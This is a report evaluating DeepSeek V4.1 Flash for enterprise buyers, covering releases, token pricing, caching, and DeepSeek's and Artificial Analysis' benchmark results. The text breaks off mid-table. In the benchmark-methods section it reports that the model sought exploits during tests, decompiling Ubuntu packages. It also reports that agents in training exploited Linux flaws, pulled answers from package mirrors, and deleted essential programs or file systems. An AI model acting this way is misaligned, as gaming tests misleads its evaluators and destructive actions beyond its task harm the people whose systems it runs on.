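# Evaluating DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for enterprise use: performance, compatibility and total cost

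## What DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is and what buyers were advised to check

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a large language model, a program that generates text in response to users' input. DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released it on 10 September 2026. The model accepts images as well as text but answers only in text. It has open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. They are under the MIT licence, which allows anyone, including businesses, to download, change and run them. The model is also cheap. Shares in the rival Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 8% in Hong Kong on the day of the release, according to Bloomberg's *China's Deepseek Unveils V4.1-Flash Model* (2026).

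Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and companies that sell access to a model usually bill by the token. V4.1 Flash has a context of one million tokens, so it can take in several long novels at once. It has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token of input and 16 billion for each token of output. The number of these active parameters largely determines how much computation a token needs. The 552 billion figure excludes another 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, which DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists separately. DeepSeek (2026) introduced the model as the smallest of a new family, but it is larger than its predecessor, V4 Flash, which had 284 billion parameters.

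### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing software. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model runs inside a scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, which is software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The scaffold sends the model a description of the bug, its standing instructions, a list of the tools and the relevant source files. The model replies with a command, such as one to run the billing tests. The scaffold runs the tests, adds the result to the end of the text and sends it all back, because the model itself keeps nothing between requests. This repeats, with the same files at the start of every request, until the tests pass or somebody stops it.

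Everything the scaffold sends counts as input tokens, and everything the model generates counts as output tokens, including the reasoning it writes before it acts. A reasoning-effort setting controls how long that reasoning runs. Because each request resends everything that came before it, input soon far exceeds output. In an example from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts ...*, a VentureBeat launch report (Franzen, 2026), sending the same 500,000 tokens of text in 100 requests adds up to 50 million input tokens.

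Processing the same half-million tokens a hundred times would be wasteful, so the provider stores the intermediate results of the first pass, called the KV cache, and lets the model continue from there. DeepSeek bills input that is already stored (a cache hit) at one-fiftieth of the rate for new input (a cache miss). The lower rate applies only to text that matches an earlier request from the beginning. A scaffold that puts the current time at the top of each request changes the first line, so the provider must process everything below it again.

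DeepSeek designed the model for this kind of work. According to the technical report, the model uses half as many active parameters on input as on output because long-running agents are becoming more common and produce so much input. The report also puts the main part of the KV cache at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4 Flash needed. At that size, the half-million tokens in Franzen's case would need about 445 megabytes of GPU memory, which matters to a provider serving thousands of such agents at once.

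The token bill alone understates the cost of a successful repair, because some attempts fail and an engineer has to check all of them. The cost per accepted task is the total spent on a set of tasks, including failures and human checking, divided by the number of results the company accepts. For example, if the agent attempts 100 repairs using $20 in tokens, checking them costs $2,000, and the company accepts 60, each accepted repair costs about $34, including 33 cents for tokens.

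### The order of releases

DeepSeek brought out seven versions of its V4 and V4.1 models between April and October 2026, some of them only weeks apart.

| Date (2026) | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4 Flash and V4 Pro, previews | Start of the V4 family |
| 31 July | V4 Flash, official version | More training; same architecture and size |
| 13 August | V4 Pro, general release | Stronger performance as an agent |
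| 21 August | V4 Flash Vision, experimental | Image input |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash | New architecture, with image input built in |
| 17 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | New weights for the same model |

The July update showed that the model names are a poor guide to quality. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company kept V4 Flash's architecture and size and repeated only the last stage of training. The newsletter article *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported that the updated text-only model still overtook the larger V4 Pro on independent tests. DeepSeek (2026) followed with the general release of V4 Pro in mid-August and promised "strong production gains". A month later the company was phasing V4 Pro out, and since 14 September it has sent every request for that model to V4.1 Flash at the lower Flash prices.

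DeepSeek meant this arrangement to last until it launched a V4.1 Pro. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* pointed out that DeepSeek gave no date for that launch. By early December 2026, neither V4.1 Pro nor a newer Flash had appeared. The newest entry on the release list in DeepSeek's documentation (DeepSeek, 2026) was the October update of V4.1 Flash.

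The October release is a new checkpoint, or fixed version of the model's weights. DeepSeek reported that it scores higher on benchmarks, completes tasks faster and produces shorter outputs than the September version. Customers of DeepSeek's own service received it without asking, since Yang (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* that the model changed while its name and price stayed the same. The developers of vLLM, a program for running models, call the release a minor update, whereas Osawa, in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*, described significant improvements that bring the model closer to the frontier. "V4.1 Flash" now refers to two checkpoints, and scores and running costs from September apply to the older one.

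### What buyers were advised to check

Companies were advised to test V4.1 Flash before adopting it, checking its performance against other low-cost models, its compatibility with the tools they already use, and its full cost. This advice came from several sources. Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, gave the most complete version, but it did so in August and was writing about V4 Flash. Gartner's *First Take* recommended a pilot, starting with non-critical work such as generating synthetic data or analysing internal documents, "to validate performance, cost and governance fit". Governance here means whether the law and a company's own rules permit the model. The three checks don't cover governance, which can settle the decision before any of them is run.

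Some of Gartner's advice about V4 Flash no longer applies to V4.1 Flash. Gartner saw V4 Flash as the main model in a tiered system, in which an agent passes a task to a heavier flagship only after repeated failures. DeepSeek's own service no longer offers a heavier model, so a company that wants this arrangement now needs a second supplier (or a host that still runs V4 Pro). Gartner also warned that V4's complicated attention design, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, might require custom software, but DeepSeek has since replaced that design. Gartner's hardware warning still applies, because the new model also relies on chips that handle numbers in a compact four-bit format.

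In its technical report, DeepSeek judged the model "capable of completing over 95% of real-world tasks", but conceded that it trailed the biggest models on scientific agent work and on images. That percentage depends on which tasks are counted, and no buyer's own tasks were included. The Next Web left open whether the benchmarks would hold up in independent testing. Much of the launch coverage compared V4.1 Flash with expensive flagships such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a narrow win over Claude Opus 5 on a coding benchmark doesn't help a company choose among cheap models. The alternatives include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash and the Contributor versions of Meta's Muse Spark. In the price list that Franzen compiled, Xiaomi's and Meta's models undercut even DeepSeek's off-peak rates for new input and output.

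If the model produces commands in a format that the billing agent's scaffold can't read, the tests never run, however good the model's reasoning. At launch, DeepSeek said that the tools WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and OpenCode fully supported V4.1 Flash. A company that wrote its own scaffold, or adapted one to another supplier's model, has no such assurance and has to check compatibility itself.

Franzen warned that comparing only the prices of uncached input can hide one of the fastest-growing parts of an agent's bill. Counting cached input favours DeepSeek, because its prices are lowest relative to the flagships' on cache hits. But the full cost also includes things that a price list omits, such as retries, long reasoning and engineers' time. DeepSeek also charges twice as much during Chinese office hours on weekdays as it does at other times. Many companies are poorly equipped to calculate these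 costs. In a VentureBeat survey of 170 enterprises in July 2026, only 47% said that they rigorously tracked what their AI computing cost and what it returned. The figure was 56% among those running AI in production at scale.

### Three ways of using the model

A buyer can rent V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek or another company, or run it on its own machines. Even if the weights are identical, evidence about one option can't replace evidence about another, because price, speed and the choice of checkpoint depend on who runs the model.

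The simplest option is to send requests to DeepSeek's API, the interface through which a customer's software calls the model on DeepSeek's computers. DeepSeek's price list and peak-hour rules cover only this option. DeepSeek also decides which checkpoint handles the requests. A buyer who tested the model through the API in early October measured a checkpoint that was no longer available under the same name two weeks later. The API also sends the buyer's text to DeepSeek, which rules out this option for some companies.

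The MIT licence also lets other companies, the hosts, run the weights on their own machines and sell access to them. Each host sets its own prices and decides when to retire a model. Doubleword, for example, served the April version of V4 Flash until 30 October 2026, three months after DeepSeek had replaced it. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4-Flash* then directed customers to the July version, which DeepSeek had withdrawn in September. This lag helps a company that has tested one version and wants to keep it. But a host need not match DeepSeek's rate for cache hits, or store the cache at all, and it may run the model at a different numerical precision or with a shorter context. Buyers who choose a host should therefore repeat the measurements of quality, speed and cost there.

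Finally, a company can download the weights and run them itself, using a serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs the model on GPUs and answers requests. DeepSeek's model page on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, gives short commands for both engines, but they work only on a machine that can hold the model. The buyer chooses the checkpoint and can keep it indefinitely. vLLM's deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, offers both the launch version and the October one, which is the default. No text has to leave the company's premises. The company pays for GPUs and the people who maintain them instead of paying per token, so the cost of each token depends on how much it uses the model. DeepSeek's launch announcement invited anyone planning a deployment of 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to get in touch. That is not a minimum, but it suggests the scale at which DeepSeek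 expects its savings on memory to pay off, and a company with a single server may not be able to run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does.

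## What DeepSeek's own benchmarks show

At launch, the fullest evidence of what V4.1 Flash can do came from DeepSeek. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lists the model's scores on 19 benchmarks beside those of six other models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two large open-weight Chinese models (Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3), and DeepSeek's own V4 Pro and V4 Flash. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way. Most of the scores are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so a score of 50 could mean that a model always solves the same half of the tasks or that it solves every task half the time.

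### What the tests ask of a model

The test most like the billing-software repair is DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch for 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. It never submitted the solutions to those projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The agent works without internet access and submits its changes to the code. According to Harbor, a platform for running such tests, the test software then applies the changes to a clean copy of the project and runs its checks there. The checks test only what the program does, so an unusual solution passes if it works.

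Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of jobs, which they carry out from a command line. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), a conference paper by Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, presented version 2.0, with 89 tasks modelled on real work. Each task has its own computer environment, a solution written by a person and a set of tests. The best models at the time scored below 65%. DeepSeek used the corrected version 2.1, on which all seven models in its comparison score above 80%. The Terminal-Bench team considers many of the older tasks too easy to separate current models, so it collected 74 harder ones for version 3.0. In these, an agent may have to produce a database snapshot, a proof that a computer can check, an engineering design file or a set of business decisions. For version 4.0, the team removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and allowed eight hours for each of the remaining 66.

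In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch, and hidden tests check the result. DeepSeek counts an attempt as a success if it scores at least 95%. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions from many fields, and DeepSeek reports separate scores with and without tools. AutomationBench covers office work, and DeepSeek cites it as evidence that the model can handle "white-collar workflows". In NL2Repo-Bench, an agent must write a complete code repository from a written description. In CyberGym, it must reproduce known security flaws, and in ExploitGym, it must turn such flaws into working attacks.

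### The September scores

The table gives DeepSeek's figures for the September checkpoint and the rival models, in percent. A dash means that DeepSeek listed no score.

| Benchmark | V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | V4 Pro | V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 54.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
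| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 37.9 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| AutomationBench | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 37.7 |
| ProgramBench | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 15.5 | – |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 65.4 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 42.0* | 42.7* | 37.8* |
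| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.9 | 63.6 | – | 59.8 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| CyberGym | 88.1 | – | 84.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 76.7 |
| ExploitGym | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 | – | 15.0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

*Text-only questions, on which V4.1 Flash scored 39.1.

DeepSeek's own figures don't support its conclusion that V4.1 Flash "can already match closed-source frontier models on the vast majority ...". The model leads or is within three points on about half of the scores DeepSeek lists for it and Claude Opus 5, and on about half of those it lists for it and GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Opus 5, it leads on five of 15 and is within three points on another two. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, it leads on seven of 16 and is within three points on two more.

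V4.1 Flash compares less well with Opus 5 on harder tasks. It leads by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails by 13.3 on version 3.0 and by 20.6 on version 4.0. DeepSeek attributes the gap on version 4.0 to scientific work that needs expert knowledge. That may be part of the reason, but the Terminal-Bench team also lists spreadsheets, database files and business decisions among the things agents must deliver, so the gap may also matter to a company with no scientists.

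Without tools, V4.1 Flash scores almost 20 points lower than Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but with tools it matches Opus 5. A likely explanation is that the model stores less knowledge in its parameters but makes good use of what it can look up or calculate. It would therefore be better suited to work where it can consult the company's documents than to work where it has to answer from memory.

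The comparison with DeepSeek's previous models is clearer. V4.1 Flash beats V4 Flash on every score that both have. It also beats the larger V4 Pro on everything except GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (90.9 against 92.4), and the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. V4 Pro remains an alternative. At launch, DeepSeek planned to send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash after 14 September, but its change log states that it decided to keep V4 Pro running with billing unchanged, in response to user demand.

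### How DeepSeek ran the tests

DeepSeek ran its benchmarks at maximum reasoning effort, 100 on a scale from 1 to 100. It recommends this setting only for the hardest tasks because the setting uses many more tokens. In vLLM, the effort defaults to 50, according to vLLM's deployment guide, so a company that keeps the default should expect somewhat lower scores.

For most of the coding tests, DeepSeek used its own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, in a minimal mode that gives the model one tool, a command line. It had trained the model in this scaffold, which probably helps the scores. On DeepSWE it followed the benchmark's official rules and used mini-SWE, another very simple scaffold. It ran AutomationBench in that benchmark's own scaffold. The model scored up to nine points lower on DeepSWE in most of the more elaborate scaffolds that companies use.

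The rival models may not have been tested under the same conditions as V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek lists a score of 34.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0, probably copied from the Terminal-Bench team, which published the same score for that model in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. The Terminal-Bench team lets agents use the internet and only instructs them not to look for solutions, whereas DeepSeek restricted its own model's access. This difference may have put V4.1 Flash at a disadvantage on this benchmark.

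To make cheating harder, DeepSeek restricted internet access and removed the Git histories, records of past changes where an agent might find the fix it has to write. It also deleted stored packages and leftover build files, such as compiled Java code. These steps can't remove anything a model memorised in training. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* explains that Terminal-Bench marks its public data with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text indicating that developers should keep the data out of training. The string works only if developers choose to exclude the marked data.

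Even with these precautions, DeepSeek caught the model looking for exploits during the tests. On CyberGym, for example, the model decompiled core Ubuntu Linux packages, turning finished programs back into readable code, to find vulnerabilities. Where it reports this behavior, DeepSeek does not say how often it happened or whether the affected attempts were discarded. The model's 88.1 on CyberGym, the highest score listed, may therefore include successes that the test's designers would not accept.

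Similar behaviour was frequent during training. Agents exploited recently disclosed flaws in Linux components and obtained answers through package mirrors, which are servers that hold copies of software. Some deleted essential programs or the whole file system. DeepSeek then tightened its limits on what each agent could access and marked an attempt as failed if the agent crashed its environment. A company that gives the model a command line would be wise to limit its access too.

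### Whether a lead of 0.2 points means anything

V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0, a difference far too small to show which model is better. DeepSeek ran each of the 113 tasks eight times, so 0.2 points is about two of 904 attempts. The public DeepSWE leaderboard, a likely source for the Opus 5 score, uses four runs per task, or 452 attempts.

Treating each attempt as an independent trial gives a rough estimate of how much such scores vary by chance. The standard error of a score is then √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. For V4.1 Flash this is √(0.742 × 0.258/904), or about 1.5 points, and for Opus 5, with 452 attempts, it is about 2.1. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.5 points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true difference could plausibly be five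 points higher or lower than the measured one.

Attempts at the same task aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its successes and failures. Scores would therefore vary less than the formula gives if the same 113 tasks were rerun, and more if the tasks were new. Either way, the lead is tiny. When DeepSeek ran the same model in four versions of one scaffold, Claude Code, the scores ranged from 68.4 to 69.8, a spread seven times the lead. The two models are effectively tied on DeepSWE, which is still a strong result for a model as cheap as V4.1 Flash.

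The 1.5-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is hardly more reliable. With 89 tasks run three times each, it amounts to four of 267 attempts. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists margins of error of 2.4 to 2.9 points for individual scores. The choice of scaffold matters even more, since Opus 5 scores 84.6 on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* and 89.1 in DeepSeek's table.

AutomationBench shows a larger lead, 4.5 points over Opus 5, but DeepSeek's figures for this test have changed. Its change log gave V4 Flash 25.1 in July and V4 Pro 31.8 in August, while the September report lists them at 37.7 and 43.2. DeepSeek labelled all four as results on the public task set, so the test version or the way of running it had presumably changed. A buyer can compare scores within the September table, with some caution about the source of the rivals' figures, but can't compare them with scores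 in the earlier announcements.

The large deficits are much harder to attribute to chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the 20.6-point deficit equals more than 13 of the 66 tasks. Even if each model had attempted each task only once, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.4 points, and the deficit is nearly two and a half times that.

### The claim about 95% of real-world tasks

DeepSeek concludes from these results that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but the highest pass rate in its table is 90.9%, on GPQA Diamond. On the tests of practical work, the model's scores range from 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 down to 20.3% on ProgramBench. It scores 54.8% on AutomationBench, which is meant to resemble ordinary office work.

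The claim could still be true, because benchmark designers choose hard tasks and discard easy ones. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because every current model solved them on all five attempts. Most of a company's daily requests may be easier than anything left in these tests, and the model might well complete 95% of them. Showing that would require a sample of ordinary requests, a definition of completion and a count of failures. Even if the figure were right, someone would still have to find the five bad results in every hundred.

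Elsewhere in the technical report, DeepSeek cautions that near-equal benchmark scores do not mean the model matches the leading closed systems on complex reasoning and unusual cases. It also warns that it does not yet fully know the limits of its new architecture. To save memory and computation, the model selects which parts of a long text to attend to and reconstructs some of its stored results only approximately. DeepSeek found no systematic loss of quality in its tests but says errors could appear in conditions it didn't try. Companies that plan to give the model very long documents, or to resume long sessions from the cache, should include such cases in their own trials.

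### The missing low-cost rivals

DeepSeek's table has no scores for cheap rivals such as GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M3, MiMo-V2.5 Flash and Muse Spark. The only low-priced alternative it lists is V4 Flash, which DeepSeek has retired. The table also leaves out the strongest models of its time. DeepSeek writes that V4.1 Flash "closely approaches" Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but gives no scores for either in its main results.

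The Terminal-Bench team's own results allow a rough comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 75.7% on version 2.1 and 14.3% on version 3.0. DeepSeek reports 90.6% and 30.0% for V4.1 Flash. These scores put V4.1 Flash well ahead of at least one cheap rival, with a proportionally larger advantage on the harder tasks. But the size of the advantage is uncertain because the models ran in different scaffolds and with different rules on internet access. DeepSeek's launch announcement, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, refers to "tests by multiple parties" without naming the parties, and only for a comparison with V4 Pro.

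### The October checkpoint

On 17 October, DeepSeek published scores for the updated weights. Ten of them have a counterpart in the September results.

| Benchmark | September | October | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| ProgramBench | 20.3 | 29.1 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 36.8 | 42.6 | 56.3 |
| AutomationBench | 54.8 | 60.5 | 50.3 |
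| Chartography (reading professional charts) | 78.9 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam (general agent work) | 31.8 | 35.4 | 28.6 |
| BabyVision (visual reasoning) | 89.6 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 65.4 | 68.2 | 75.3 |
| ZeroBench (hard image questions) | 49.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |

All ten scores rose, though some of the gains are too small to mean much alone. The 2.8-point gain on DeepSWE, for example, is less than 1.5 standard errors if DeepSeek again ran each task eight times. But ten scores would rarely all rise by chance, so the October weights are very probably better than the September ones.

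The biggest gain, 11.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, is also the hardest to interpret, because DeepSeek tested the September checkpoint in its own scaffold and the October one in Claude Code. Some of the rise could come from the switch, although on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the September checkpoint did slightly worse in Claude Code than in DeepSeek's scaffold. If the same holds for version 4.0, the true improvement is at least as large as the reported one. vLLM's deployment guide repeats the September and October scores as an example of the improvement.

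The update narrowed the gap in several of the ten comparisons with Claude Opus 5 but did not change which model leads in any of them. It moved V4.1 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ProgramBench and Chartography. Both rivals had newer versions by then. Claude Opus 5.5 scores three points higher than Opus 5 on Vals AI's leaderboard.

DeepSeek's October list has no new results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 or 3.0, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, or any of the three security tests, so buyers have only the September scores for these.

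## How independent tests rank it against other low-cost models

Independent tests rank V4.1 Flash among the better low-cost models, but not first. In November 2026, the October checkpoint scored 33 out of 100 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability. Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both scored 36, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 28, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models independently of their developers. It runs every model under the same conditions and covers the low-cost rivals missing from DeepSeek's table.

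### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, with nine benchmarks in four groups of equal weight.

| Group (25% each) | Benchmarks and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
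| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The October checkpoint scored 28% on FrontierCode, for example, which adds 0.15 × 28 = 4.2 points to its total. Its 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science adds just under two points.

AA-Briefcase is the benchmark most like office work. Its 91 tasks come from simulated multi-week business projects. The agent receives files such as spreadsheets, emails, interview transcripts and board papers, and has to produce finished documents without internet access. AI judges check each document against a list of requirements and compare it with another model's version. Their judgments produce a chess-style Elo rating, which the index converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000.

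FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Models must make 132 changes to real open-source projects, and the benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would accept them. A change that fails any essential check scores zero. This is stricter than passing the billing tests in the earlier example, and closer to what an engineer reviewing the repair would want.

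Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE, and AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode in its own scaffold, Stirrup, so developers can't choose the scaffold that best suits their model. But a company that uses a model in a different scaffold may get different results. Benchmarks with private questions or answers make up 60% of version 5, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

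AI models do much of the grading, including GPT-5.6 Luna, a direct rival of V4.1 Flash. This probably matters little where the grader only compares an answer with a known correct one. Judging which of two business reports is better leaves more room for bias, so Artificial Analysis draws those judges from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### The September results

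The September checkpoint scored 40 on version 4.3 of the index, which had ten benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* compares it with a SpaceXAI model that has almost the same score but costs at least five times as much per token.

| Benchmark | V4.1 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.3 | 40 | 39 |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1424 | 1283 |
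| GDPval-AA, work tasks from 44 occupations (Elo) | 1632 | 1430 |
| AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business apps | 69% | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% | 11% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 52% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 43% |
| GDP.pdf, reasoning about professional documents | 13% | 19% |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 14% | 15% |
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long texts | 84% | 79% |
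| AA-Omniscience, factual questions (−100 to 100) | −5 | 25 |

V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.5 have similar totals but very different strengths, so the totals are little help in deciding which one suits a company's work. V4.1 Flash is the better agent. Its 202-point lead on GDPval-AA means that, on the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer its work about three times in four. Grok 4.5 is much more reliable on facts.

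GDP.pdf has an unusually strict marking rule, which could explain why the two results on long documents look contradictory. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 requirements in total, or about 13 each, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement for its task. If V4.1 Flash met each requirement with the same probability p, independently of the others, its score of 13% would imply p^12.75 = 0.13, so p would be about 0.85. It could therefore be getting most of each answer right and still failing 87% of the tasks. Even the leader on this benchmark in October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, passed only 33%. When these models analyse contracts or technical reports, most of their answers to questions this hard are likely to have something missing or wrong.

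V4.1 Flash generated 194 output tokens per second, nearly four times as many as Grok 4.5. Its lead was much smaller on whole tasks because it reasons at length, and the average task took 414 seconds, compared with 505 for Grok. A 500-token reply takes about 14 seconds, including ten of reasoning. The October checkpoint generates 230 tokens per second, the sixth-highest speed among 79 open-weight models in its size class, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. These speeds are for rented access and may be quite different on a company's own GPUs.

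### How the scores compare with DeepSeek's

Artificial Analysis measured a score of 39% on the 2,158 Humanity's Last Exam questions without images, almost the same as the 39.1% DeepSeek reported for text-only questions.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's test and 31.2% in DeepSeek's own. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, which gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. The scaffold may also have contributed. DeepSeek used the one it had trained the model in, whereas Artificial Analysis limits the agent to 500 steps and never shortens the record of its work.

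The largest difference is on AutomationBench, a set of office workflows from the software company Zapier, where Artificial Analysis reported 69% and DeepSeek reported 54.8%. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, so 69% is not the share of workflows that the model finishes. An agent that meets three of a task's four objectives gets 75%, or nothing if it breaks a rule it was supposed to respect. If DeepSeek counted only fully completed tasks, partial credit would account for much of the gap. The tasks also differ, since Artificial Analysis uses 657 private ones and DeepSeek used the public set.

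DeepSeek's claim that V4.1 Flash outperforms V4 Pro also holds up. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) quotes a launch-day post in which Artificial Analysis announced that V4.1 Flash had overtaken the larger V4 Pro on the index. DeepSeek's reported scores are therefore credible where outsiders have repeated the test. The early outside evidence, though, pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability, as Franzen reported at launch.

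### Factual questions without a source

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows and whether it admits what it doesn't know. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering, and the model must answer from memory. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer costs nothing. The score is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

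A score of −5 means that V4.1 Flash gave five more wrong answers than correct ones for every 100 questions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, more than half of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. If it answered every question, about 47 were right and 53 wrong. If it declined 30, about 32 were right and 38 wrong.

The questions are hard, so the error rate on everyday ones should be lower. But V4.1 Flash still often guesses when it would do better to decline. An employee who asks about an obscure tax rule may get an invented answer that looks like a correct one.

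Muse Ember, by contrast, declines to answer 64% of the questions and answers only 21.1% correctly, Artificial Analysis found. That leaves at most 15% wrong and gives it a score of at least 6. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answers more questions correctly, at 50.5%. V4.1 Flash's score of −5 in September means it answered at most 47.5% correctly. The two rivals' results come from a revised set of questions, so the comparison is approximate, but the revision doesn't explain their better results, because scores on the revised set are about two points lower on average.

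As with Humanity's Last Exam, the weakness matters most where the model can't look anything up. A chatbot that answers staff or customers needs access to reliable documents, and someone should check that its answers come from those documents.

### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in 2026, and a buyer who overlooks this could conclude that DeepSeek's models were getting worse.

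| Date (2026) | Index version | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | 4.1 | V4 Flash, July version | 50 |
| 17 August | 4.1.1 | V4 Pro, August version | 53 |
| September | 4.3 | V4.1 Flash, September checkpoint | 40 |
| October | 4.3.2 | V4.1 Flash, October checkpoint | 45 |
| 27 October | 5 | V4.1 Flash, October checkpoint | 32 |
| 9 November | 5 | V4.1 Flash, October checkpoint | 33 |

V4.1 Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on the same tests. Its score of 40 is not directly comparable with V4 Pro's 53, which is derived from a comparison by the software developer Willison (2026), because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its set of tests between the two scores. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, which had become too easy to separate the best models.

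The fall from 45 to 32 in October has a similar cause, since the same model was given harder tests. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, on which the September checkpoint had scored the equivalent of 57%, 52% and 84%. It added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, on which the October checkpoint scored 28% and 13%.

Other open-weight models also lost ground, and the gap between the best of them and the overall leader grew from three points to 12. V4.1 Flash's low total is more likely due to a lack of scientific skill and general knowledge than to training on public test questions. Another possible explanation for the wider gap is that open-weight developers had trained on those questions and the new private tests exposed this. That fits the results less well, because the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public. V4.1 Flash also did slightly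 better on the private FrontierCode than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which has a total of 50.

Raschka's (2026) gallery comparing language model designs stores version 4.3.2 and version 5 scores separately for this reason. A company that keeps its own list of candidates should do the same, and also record the checkpoint and reasoning effort for each score. Effort can change the total score a lot. On version 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. V4.1 Flash's scores are for maximum effort.

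### The low-cost rivals

The closest rivals are Muse Ember, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. All three have the same prices for new input and output, slightly below DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

| Model | Index v5 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
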